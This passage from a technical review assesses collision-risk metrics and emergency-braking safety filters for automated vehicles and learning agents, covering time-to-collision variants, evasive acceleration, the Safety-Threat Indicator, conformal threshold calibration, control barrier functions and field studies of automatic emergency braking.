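GSSM separated dangerous from harmless sequences no better than the motion-based metrics on the 100-Car data, but far better on SHRP2. The learned ranking had the highest score on both datasets, and its training used no SHRP2 data, so it had not memorised the SHRP2 crashes. On SHRP2, however, it had no clear advantage over GSSM when both were set to detect 90% of the crashes, with each reaching a precision of about 94%.

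The learned ranking may score higher on the 100-Car data largely because it uses several kinds of information at once. A weighted combination of time advantage, the emergency index and GSSM scored 96.5% there, almost as much as the neural network. The combination's lead time was shorter, at 3.6 seconds, and the paper does not report its performance on SHRP2.

These scores are based on few sequences. The 100-Car results come from five rounds of testing, each using a different fifth of the data, with about 36 dangerous and 26 harmless sequences per round. The difference between catching 90% and 100% of the dangerous sequences is about four sequences per round. The paper does not give the number of crashes for SHRP2.

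The harmless 100-Car sequences were also easy to recognise, because the researchers removed any sequence with braking above 1.5 m/s² in case it contained a hidden danger. This is sensible for training, but it removes brisk yet harmless braking, where a warning system would be most likely to give false alarms.

Another weakness of the lead times is that each average includes only the crashes the metric caught. A metric that warns four seconds before half the crashes and misses the rest has a longer average lead time than one that warns three seconds before all of them.

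### Why two-dimensional TTC collapsed

Two-dimensional TTC appears to perform very poorly on SHRP2. Its precision was 0.00% and its discrimination score was 52.00%, both when it had to catch at least 80% of the crashes and when it had to catch at least 90%.

The precision of zero is probably a placeholder that the scoring software entered because no usable threshold reached the required recall. A true zero would mean that every alarm was false, which is impossible if the metric caught 80% of the crashes. Even a threshold so high that every sequence raises an alarm would catch all the crashes, with a precision equal to their share of the data. The identical discrimination scores also suggest that the zero is a placeholder, since averages over two different ranges would normally differ.

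The likely cause is that two-dimensional TTC is infinite whenever the two vehicles would miss each other at constant speed and heading. If it stays infinite until shortly before a crash, or throughout the recording, no finite threshold gives a warning in time. The 100-Car results show a milder form of the same weakness. Two-dimensional TTC had a precision of 99% when it had to detect 80% of the dangerous sequences, but only 65% when it had to detect 90%, compared with 58% for an alarm on every sequence.

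Two-dimensional TTC thus seems to have missed more than a fifth of the SHRP2 crashes at any usable threshold, which is a serious failure. But at some threshold, at least 90% of its alarms must have been justified, since otherwise the table could not give it a lead time. The scoring method nevertheless makes the metric appear never to be right.

### Real crashes against close encounters

Two-dimensional TTC does better in a test with more crashes and harder comparisons. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 658 reconstructed real crashes and 44,180 encounters that ended without a crash. The paper's own metric, evasive acceleration, is the smallest constant relative acceleration between two road users, in any direction, that would prevent contact.

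Unlike TTC, this depends on how far a road user has to move to avoid the collision. If a cyclist will hit the side of a car in two seconds, her TTC is two seconds wherever on the side she is heading. She needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.1 m/s² if she is heading for the rear corner and has to shift her path by 20 centimetres, but 1.25 m/s² if she is heading for the middle and has to shift it by 2.5 metres.

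The example also shows why TTC jumps. As the cyclist steers away from the corner, the required acceleration shrinks steadily to zero. TTC keeps falling because she is still getting closer, then becomes infinite as soon as her predicted path clears the car, even by a millimetre. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern when one car gave way to another at a junction. Two-dimensional TTC reached its lowest value, 1.64 seconds, when the required acceleration had already dropped to 0.07 m/s² and the conflict was practically over.

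To compare the metrics fairly, Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds so that each metric raised an alarm in the same share of the harmless encounters. An alarm counted only if it stayed on until the last recorded moment before the crash. The table shows the median lead times.

| Metric | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
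| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |

Adding the second dimension lengthened the lead time of both older metrics at every threshold. The choice between time and braking mattered less. Two-dimensional TTC gave slightly earlier warnings when many false alarms were acceptable, and two-dimensional required deceleration did when few were. The stricter thresholds are the realistic ones, because in city traffic the 10% threshold would produce an alert about every four minutes and the 0.5% threshold about every 77 minutes.

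But the way Cheng and colleagues chose the harmless encounters puts TTC at a disadvantage. They included an encounter only if TTC or one of two related metrics had fallen to five seconds or less. This favours encounters where TTC was low but no crash followed, and leaves out those where a high TTC correctly indicated safety. The crashes and the harmless encounters also came from different sources, so differences in how people recorded or reconstructed the motion may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. Evasive acceleration is probably the better metric, given its large lead, but an independent test could well find a smaller lead.

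Three seconds before impact, no metric was very informative about whether an encounter would end in a crash. Evasive acceleration removed 11% of the uncertainty, and TTC removed 2%. One second before impact, the figures were 76% and 35%. These results are compatible with the learned ranking's average lead times of four to six seconds, because the 100-Car test separates crashes and near-crashes from calm driving, whereas Cheng and colleagues separate crashes from close encounters that ended well. A metric may detect a conflict several seconds ahead without predicting whether somebody will resolve it.

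### Counting the escape routes that remain

A car can be in danger before anything is on a collision course with it, if it has nowhere left to go. Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *iPrism*, measure this directly. Their software simulates many combinations of acceleration and steering, and works out how much of the road the car could safely reach in the next few seconds. It then repeats the calculation as if the other vehicles were not there. The Safety-Threat Indicator (STI) is the share of this space that the others take away:

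*STI = (space without the others − space with them) / space without the others*

If the car could reach 200 square metres on an empty road but only 50 in traffic, the STI is 0.75. An STI of 1 means the car has no escape route left, so at that value the metric matches a precise metric that uses the same motion model. Removing only one vehicle from the calculation shows how much that vehicle contributes to the STI.

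Cui and colleagues tested the STI in a driving simulator on 4,810 dangerous scenarios, 1,577 of which ended in a crash with their standard driving software. The STI had an average lead time of 3.69 seconds, compared with 0.83 for TTC and 1.38 for the distance to the nearest vehicle in the car's path. Lead times varied widely between scenarios.

| Scenario | TTC | Distance | STI |
|---|---|---|---|
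| A car catches up from behind and cuts in | 0 s | 0 s | 2.94 s |
| A car ahead in the next lane cuts in | 0 s | 0 s | 8.37 s |
| The car ahead slows to a stop | 3.30 s | 5.50 s | 2.22 s |
| A car hits the agent from behind | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1.23 s |

TTC and distance gave no warning of the cut-ins because both cover only vehicles in the car's path. They gave more lead time than the STI when the car ahead slowed down, which is the situation they are designed for.

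The comparison favors the STI in two ways. Cui and colleagues calculated it from the other vehicles' actual future paths, which no car on the road can know. They also counted lead time from the moment a metric's risk rose above zero and stayed there until the crash. Any vehicle that blocks part of the next lane is enough to raise the STI above zero. In recordings of ordinary driving, the median STI was 0.09, so an alarm at any value above zero would be on more than half the time. The 3.69 seconds therefore measure how long other vehicles had been restricting the car before the crash. The comparison would need an alarm threshold and a false-alarm rate to show how early a usable warning would have come.

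A second experiment is more convincing because it relied on predicted paths. Cui and colleagues trained a controller to brake to keep the STI low, and compared it with an emergency brake triggered by TTC. The controller prevented 252 of 519 crashes with cars that cut in from behind and 167 of 170 with cars that cut in from ahead. The TTC-based brake prevented none of these crashes. When the car ahead slowed down, the TTC-based brake prevented 108 of 118 crashes and the controller prevented 103.

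To check that the STI was responsible, they also trained a controller without it. This controller did as well as the one trained with the STI when the car ahead slowed down, but prevented only six of the 689 cut-in crashes. The STI clearly helped the controller learn when to brake, at least in these scenarios. The scenarios of each type were variations on one script, and the controller had trained on an example of each type it was tested on.

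Calculating the STI took 0.61 seconds on average, which is too long for a filter that must respond within a tenth of a second. The trained controller does not need to calculate the STI while driving, and it chose an action in 0.012 seconds.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

A junction may have only four crashes in a year, and chance alone makes a rate based on four crashes uncertain by about half. The same junction may have hundreds of encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, so traffic researchers would like to use these encounters instead of crashes, but they disagree about whether they can.

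Li and colleagues see no consensus on which TTC marks real danger, except at very low values, and note that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The relationship between near-miss and crash counts also varies with the place, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that such metrics can rank encounters by severity but cannot reliably give the probability of a crash.

Salah and colleagues agree that a count of encounters below a threshold is not an estimate of crash risk, but describe how to get one using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used for floods. The method fits a curve to the most dangerous encounters and extends it to the point of contact. Researchers have applied it to recordings from drones and surveillance cameras. One group used two-dimensional TTC calculated from automated cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco,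 Phoenix and Los Angeles.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a junction has 1,000 encounters a year with a minimum time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds, 100 below 1.0 second and 10 below 0.5 seconds. The number falls by a factor of ten with each half-second reduction in the threshold, so extending the pattern to a TTC of zero gives one crash a year.

The last step is the weak point. Most drivers who come within half a second of a crash are braking or swerving as hard as they can, which would make the true number of crashes lower than one. But some drivers are looking at their phones and do not react at all, so they go on to crash. If five of the ten encounters were of this kind, there would be five crashes. Ten encounters cannot show which pattern is right. Li and colleagues make the same objection more generally, saying that the method depends on strong assumptions about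 the shape of the curve that are hard to check.

They still want to use near misses, however, because they argue that learning from crashes alone wastes data. They propose simulating what would have happened in real near misses if, for instance, a driver had reacted later. A near miss that becomes a crash when the reaction is slightly slower then counts for more than one that would still have ended safely. This adds the missing information about reactions, but it relies on simulating drivers, whose behaviour in emergencies Li and colleagues themselves consider hard to model.

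Part of the disagreement arises because the predictions serve different purposes. Suppose one junction has 1,000 near misses a year, two of which end in crashes, and another has 500, one of which ends in a crash. The near-miss counts correctly predict which junction is more dangerous, even though 99.8% of near misses at both end safely. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) studies this kind of prediction, examining hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road. A road authority can use such a relationship to choose which junction to rebuild, but a car that braked hard at every near miss at the first junction would brake unnecessarily 998 times out of 1,000.

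Even comparisons between places hold only if the drivers are similar. An automated car that reacts within a tenth of a second can still stop at a lower TTC than a distracted human can. If such cars became common at one junction, its near misses might increase while its crashes decreased, and a formula based on human drivers would then give the junction a higher estimated risk than before.

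## Setting thresholds and intervening

A metric can prevent collisions only if a rule turns its value into an action. The designer has to decide what threshold triggers the action, how long the metric must stay past it, and how strongly the agent intervenes.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A safety filter that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 0.1% of its decisions in harmless situations are false alarms, it intervenes needlessly 36 times an hour. If the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, the filter gives 36,000 false alarms for each justified one, and its precision is below 0.003% even if it never misses a danger.

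To cut this to one needless stop in 10,000 hours, the filter can make only one such error in 360 million decisions. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would still make a total of 30,000 needless stops a year.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. Suppose a designer considers one collision as bad as 1,000 needless emergency stops, and braking would certainly prevent the collision. Braking is then worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. For a gentle correction that is a tenth as disruptive, the threshold is 0.01%. Many systems therefore act in stages, as TCAS II does with its traffic and resolution advisories.

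A warning is the mildest intervention, but it works only if it comes early enough for a person to react and the person does so. CarExplore's *The Numbers Don’t Lie*, which summarises a large American study of crash records, reports 13% fewer rear-end crashes for cars that only warn the driver and 49% fewer for cars that also brake automatically.

### Waiting for another reading

The usual protection against momentary errors is to act only if several consecutive readings agree. If each reading has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the probability of two false readings in a row is one in a million. At 10 readings per second, that means about one false alarm every 28 hours. Requiring three in a row reduces this to about one every 28,000 hours.

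Confirmation removes flickering noise far better than consistent mistakes, and real errors are rarely independent between scans. A steel plate in the road that looks like an obstacle in one scan will probably look like one in the next. If each false reading had an even chance of recurring in the following scan, 18 of the 36 false alarms an hour would remain under a two-scan rule and nine under a three-scan rule.

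It also delays braking for real obstacles, as the three-frame rule did in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations, and it lowers recall. If the sensor detects a real obstacle in 90% of scans, it will detect that obstacle in all of any given three consecutive scans only 73% of the time. One missed detection restarts the count.

### Braking at the last moment or easing off early

A switching filter allows an action if the backup policy could still prevent a collision afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the backup policy. The filter can check this by simulating the backup policy from the predicted next state until the agent is at rest, which is much faster than searching all possible manoeuvres. If the prediction is correct, the backup policy can still prevent a collision whenever the filter refuses an action.

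The result depends on the backup action. A filter that can only brake will treat a situation as lost once braking can't prevent a collision, even if the car could still swerve. Such a filter can also leave an agent stuck. In the maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a filter with the full state, including the block's position, braked the ball at least once in half of the runs with a reachable goal. In 22% of those runs, the ball neither touched anything nor reached the goal in the time allowed.

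Automatic emergency braking in cars works similarly. Kelly Funkhouser of Consumer Reports says these systems act only at the last possible second, so many drivers never experience them intervening.

A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. It limits how fast the safety value may fall:

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

Here *h* is the safety value and *α* is a constant the designer chooses. With *α* = 1 per second, a safety value of 10 metres may fall no faster than 10 metres per second, and a value of 2 metres no faster than 2 metres per second. At zero it may not fall at all, so an agent that satisfies the condition can approach the limit but never cross it. The filter changes a proposed action only as much as the condition requires.

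For a car driving towards a wall, *h* is the braking margin without a reaction delay, *m = d − v²/(2a)*. If the car brakes at a rate of *b*, the distance shrinks by *v* metres per second and the stopping distance shrinks by *vb/a*. The margin therefore falls at a rate of *v(1 − b/a)*. Putting this into the condition gives the least braking that the filter has to apply:

*b ≥ a(1 − αm/v)*

The table compares both filters for a car at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², with *α* = 1 per second.

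| Distance to wall | Braking margin | Switching filter | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.75 m | No braking | No braking |
| 14.25 m | 8 m | No braking | 1.6 m/s² |
| 11.25 m | 5 m | No braking | 4 m/s² |
| 8.25 m | 2 m | No braking | 6.4 m/s² |
| 6.25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 10 m/s. A car with the control barrier function would already have slowed down. It would start to brake 16.25 metres from the wall, and its braking would peak at less than 5 m/s².

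Gradual braking also makes measurement errors less serious. If the measured distance is a metre too short, the control barrier function brakes 0.8 m/s² harder than it should. With the switching filter, the same error near the threshold causes full braking when there should be none. However, the control barrier function starts braking ten metres earlier, so it also slows the car for obstacles that would have moved out of the way in time. The designer can adjust this trade-off by changing *α*. Intervention starts 8.25 metres from the wall with *α* = 5 per second, and 26.25 metres from it with *α* = 0.5 per second.

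The guarantee holds only if *h* accounts for the limits of the brakes. If the designer uses the plain distance *d* as *h*, the condition becomes *v ≤ αd*. With *α* = 1 per second, the filter first intervenes at 20 metres for a car travelling at 20 m/s, but the car needs 25 metres to stop. A control barrier function also relies on the slope of *h*, which is a weak point of learned metrics.

### Calibrating a threshold on recorded hazards

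The braking margin has a natural threshold at zero, but the output of a neural network usually does not. Conformal calibration finds a threshold for that output using recorded hazards excluded from the training data.

Suppose a higher score means more danger, there are 99 recorded hazards, and the filter is allowed to miss 5% of hazards. The designer sets the threshold at the fifth lowest of the 99 scores. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are sorted. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for *n* hazards and a permitted miss rate of *δ*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is *δ(n + 1)* rounded down.

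This works for any score, however poor, and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It does need enough hazards for *k* to be at least 1. A miss rate of 2% requires 49 hazards and a rate of 0.1% requires 999, which may be hard to find if the hazards are crashes. In the maze experiment, 598 calibration runs contained a hazard. The experimenters took one hazard from each run and used the 11th lowest score for a miss rate of 2%.

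A bad score still causes false alarms. The table shows the share of safe actions that two of the maze filters rejected at different permitted miss rates.

| Permitted miss rate | World model trained without safety labels | Separate encoder trained on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

The guarantee applies per hazardous action, so a robot that proposes 50 of them an hour will still carry out one an hour, on average, at a miss rate of 2%. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of hazard, which is why the filter that ignored the block could meet its target.

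The most serious practical limitation is that new hazards must resemble the recorded ones. The maze recordings contain random pushes, but planning software proposes pushes that lead towards a goal, which may be dangerous in different ways. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* leaves a guarantee for a planner's actions to future work. Similarly, a car maker's calibration on summer driving may not suit winter driving.

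### Relating a cheap score to measured losses

Conformal calibration needs labels that mark each action as safe or hazardous. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how much an agent loses if it makes mistakes. Their measure of danger, which they call true criticality, is

*c = E[R with the agent's own actions] − E[R after n random actions]*

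where *R* is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and *E* is the average over many repetitions. After the *n* random actions, the agent carries on as usual. An agent cannot do this during operation, because it would have to replay the same moment many times. It therefore uses a cheap score, such as the difference between the rewards it predicts for its best and its worst action. If this difference is large, the choice of action presumably matters a lot.

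To relate the approximate score to the measured loss, Grushin and colleagues recorded both in 1,000 simulated episodes for each number of random actions. They turned the results into a lookup table of safety margins. A safety margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take with at most about a 5% chance of losing more than a chosen amount. The table can be used even when the relationship between score and loss is noisy, because it accounts for the spread in losses.

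They tested this on the Atari game BeamRider with two agents trained by different methods, APE-X and A3C. When the permitted loss was one unit of reward, the APE-X agent had an average margin of 4.7 random actions. Its margin was still 4.5 four steps before it lost its ship, and 2.0 one step before. The A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 and had fallen to 3.4 four steps before the loss. Both margins dropped as danger approached, but the APE-X agent's dropped very late. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, even four steps would leave too little time for the human oversight that Grushin and colleagues have in mind.

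They also report that the approximate score was in the top 5% of its values just before 22% of APE-X's ship losses and 47% of A3C's. An alarm set at that threshold would therefore miss more than half of either agent's losses. It would also sound on one decision in twenty, or 1,800 times an hour at ten decisions a second.

Another limitation of the definition is that it measures how much mistakes affect the outcome, not how dangerous the situation is. When a collision has become unavoidable, random actions hardly make the outcome worse, so the measured loss is close to zero and the safety margin is large. A supervisor can use safety margins to see when an agent's choices matter most, but an emergency brake needs a danger metric that stays high until the crash.

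### A brake with two triggers

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) combines a position threshold, a time threshold and confirmation over several scans. The paper's system is a last resort for an automated car whose main software has overlooked something. It has its own laser scanner, mounted low at the front, and a small computer that can apply the brakes. The main software sends it only the planned path.

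From this path, the system calculates the strip of road the car's body will sweep over and ignores everything outside it. The shape of the strip matters in bends. In a simulation, Pan and colleagues placed a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path and varied the tightness of the curve and the car's speed, up to 30 km/h. With their strip, the car detected the cylinder and stopped in time in every trial. With a simpler parallelogram, the car also detected the cylinder every time, but so late that it hit it in 36.1% of trials. With a strip traced by the car's two rear corners, the car failed to detect the cylinder in 57.7% of trials.

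The position trigger works before the software has tracked an object long enough to know its speed. It applies the brakes if the object is inside an emergency zone in two consecutive scans, or immediately if the object is very close and blocks enough of the strip. An object enters this zone when the braking margin falls to the size of a safety buffer. The trigger switches off once the software has a stable track.

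The time trigger uses the tracked motion and considers only objects that will still be in the strip when the car reaches them. It applies the brakes if, in three consecutive scans, either full braking can hardly be delayed any longer or the required deceleration reaches the 7.5 m/s² that the brakes can deliver.

When neither trigger is met, the system combines two partial scores between 0 and 1:

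*R = 1 − (1 − R_position)(1 − R_time)*

The agent brakes if *R* is at least 0.89 in two consecutive scans. Two scores of 0.7 give an *R* of 0.91, so two moderately worrying signs can reach the threshold together although neither would alone.

Pan and colleagues tested the rule in two campaigns of 200,000 simulated encounters, with the car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h and noise added to the measurements. In one campaign the vehicle ahead braked, and in the other a pedestrian-sized target crossed the car's path. They counted a collision as avoidable if braking at the earliest possible moment would have prevented it.

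| | Lead vehicle brakes | Target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable, but no brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Harmless encounters | 18 | 71,497 |
| Harmless, but braked | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.12%) |

Almost every encounter in the lead-vehicle campaign would have ended in a crash, so a rule that braked in every trial would have missed no crashes and had the same 99.99% precision. Only 18 encounters were harmless, which is too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Four of them set off false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%. The combined score gave the first command in 199,484 trials and the time trigger in only 406, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well the time trigger would work by itself.

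In the 75 misses, the car approached a stopped vehicle slowly, and neither time nor required deceleration became urgent before contact. At 3 km/h, the lowest speed in the campaign, a car needs less than five centimetres to stop. The score for required deceleration starts to rise only when the car needs 60% of its full braking, eight centimetres from the obstacle. The car covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second, which may be too short for even two scans. Noise in the simulated speed measurements probably contributed too. The typical error was 0.5 m/s, more than half of the car's actual speed, so the measured closing speed could fall close to zero and restart the count.

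The crossing campaign is the harder test because the system cannot see the target until it enters the strip. In 73% of the collisions, even braking at the first scan would have been too late. In the avoidable collisions, the system often ran out of time because the position trigger switches off after three scans, and the remaining rules then treat a narrow target as urgent only when it is already close.

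The 24.2% probably understates the problem, because it treats every brake command as a success, whether or not the collision was prevented. Commands in such cases came an average of 0.35 seconds before impact, when full braking had to begin within another 0.05 seconds to prevent the collision. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, so many of these commands probably came too late. The system also gave a command in only about 12,400 of the 93,840 unavoidable collisions, where braking could have made some impacts less severe.

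Pan and colleagues chose this balance to avoid needless stops. They argue that the main software should handle any crossing that stays visible for several scans, leaving the last-resort brake for sudden intrusions. This is reasonable if the two fail in different situations. But the campaign samples all kinds of crossings rather than just those the main software would miss, so it cannot measure how often both would fail together.

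A false-alarm rate of 1.12% per encounter means one emergency stop for every 89 harmless crossings of this type. A car in a busy city centre might meet that many in a day.

### Emergency braking on the road

Ordinary cars already provide large-scale evidence. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new cars, vans and pickups in the United States. They have now met the last target, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a report by IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. The promised performance was modest, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph. Many current systems do much better.

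The brakes prevent crashes. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a collaboration between car makers and the US road safety regulator, compared cars with and without the system, using records of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It reports that the system reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. An analysis that used each vehicle's mileage found a 50% reduction, so the effect is probably not due to cars with the system being driven less.

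MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. The study recorded whether a car had the system, not whether the driver had left it on, so a system that is switched on may prevent more crashes than these figures suggest. For collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9%.

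Crossing traffic is also difficult for production cars. *Braking Bad* (2022), a report by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that two types of intersection crash, side impacts and left turns in front of oncoming traffic, accounted for 39.2% of deaths in a large group of two-car collisions. KBNW News reported that the cars AAA tested avoided a stationary vehicle in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but crashed in every intersection test.

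AAA tested four 2026 models with braking systems designed for intersections. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four avoided a crash in the standard left-turn test, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into the test car's path instead. This is progress since 2022, but it also suggests that passing a standard test is a poor predictor of performance in a slightly different manoeuvre. A sample of four cars is too small to show how common the weakness is.

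Speed also limits automatic braking. *Automatic Emergency Braking Is Improving But Not at High Speeds Yet* (2024) reports that in AAA's 2024 tests, three of four cars avoided a collision at 45 mph and none did at 55 mph. The critical TTC rises with speed, reaching 1.7 seconds at 62 mph for a car that brakes at 8 m/s². The system therefore has to decide earlier, when it is less certain what the other road user will do, and a lower threshold for intervening causes more false alarms.

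Needless braking already worries some drivers. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven people have filed a legal complaint because their cars braked suddenly without warning, in one case on a motorway at 100 km/h. The Transport Ministry is investigating whether software or sensors were at fault. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes an earlier American case, in which the regulator investigated about 250,000 lorries after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Such complaints show that drivers experience unexplained braking, but not how often, because most drivers who experience it probably never file one.

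A short track test cannot show that needless braking is rare. For heavy vehicles, the US government proposed two checks for false braking, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA and FMCSA issue notice of proposed rulemaking requiring AEB systems*. The vehicle has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking. These checks catch a system that makes either mistake every time. But to show with 95% confidence that needless stops occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours of driving without one.

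The American rule for cars raises the demands on both sides of this trade-off. It requires systems that work at up to 90 mph, prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in darkness. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. The current deadline stands unless the government adopts the change, as the law firm Nelson Mullins points out in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

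Almost all new cars already have emergency braking, so the delay would mainly affect how well it has to work. Two more years could spare drivers a system that brakes for no reason at motorway speed, but would also postpone a requirement aimed at night-time pedestrian crashes, where current systems help least. How to weigh these two effects depends largely on the false-alarm rate, and the regulator has asked manufacturers and the public for data on it.
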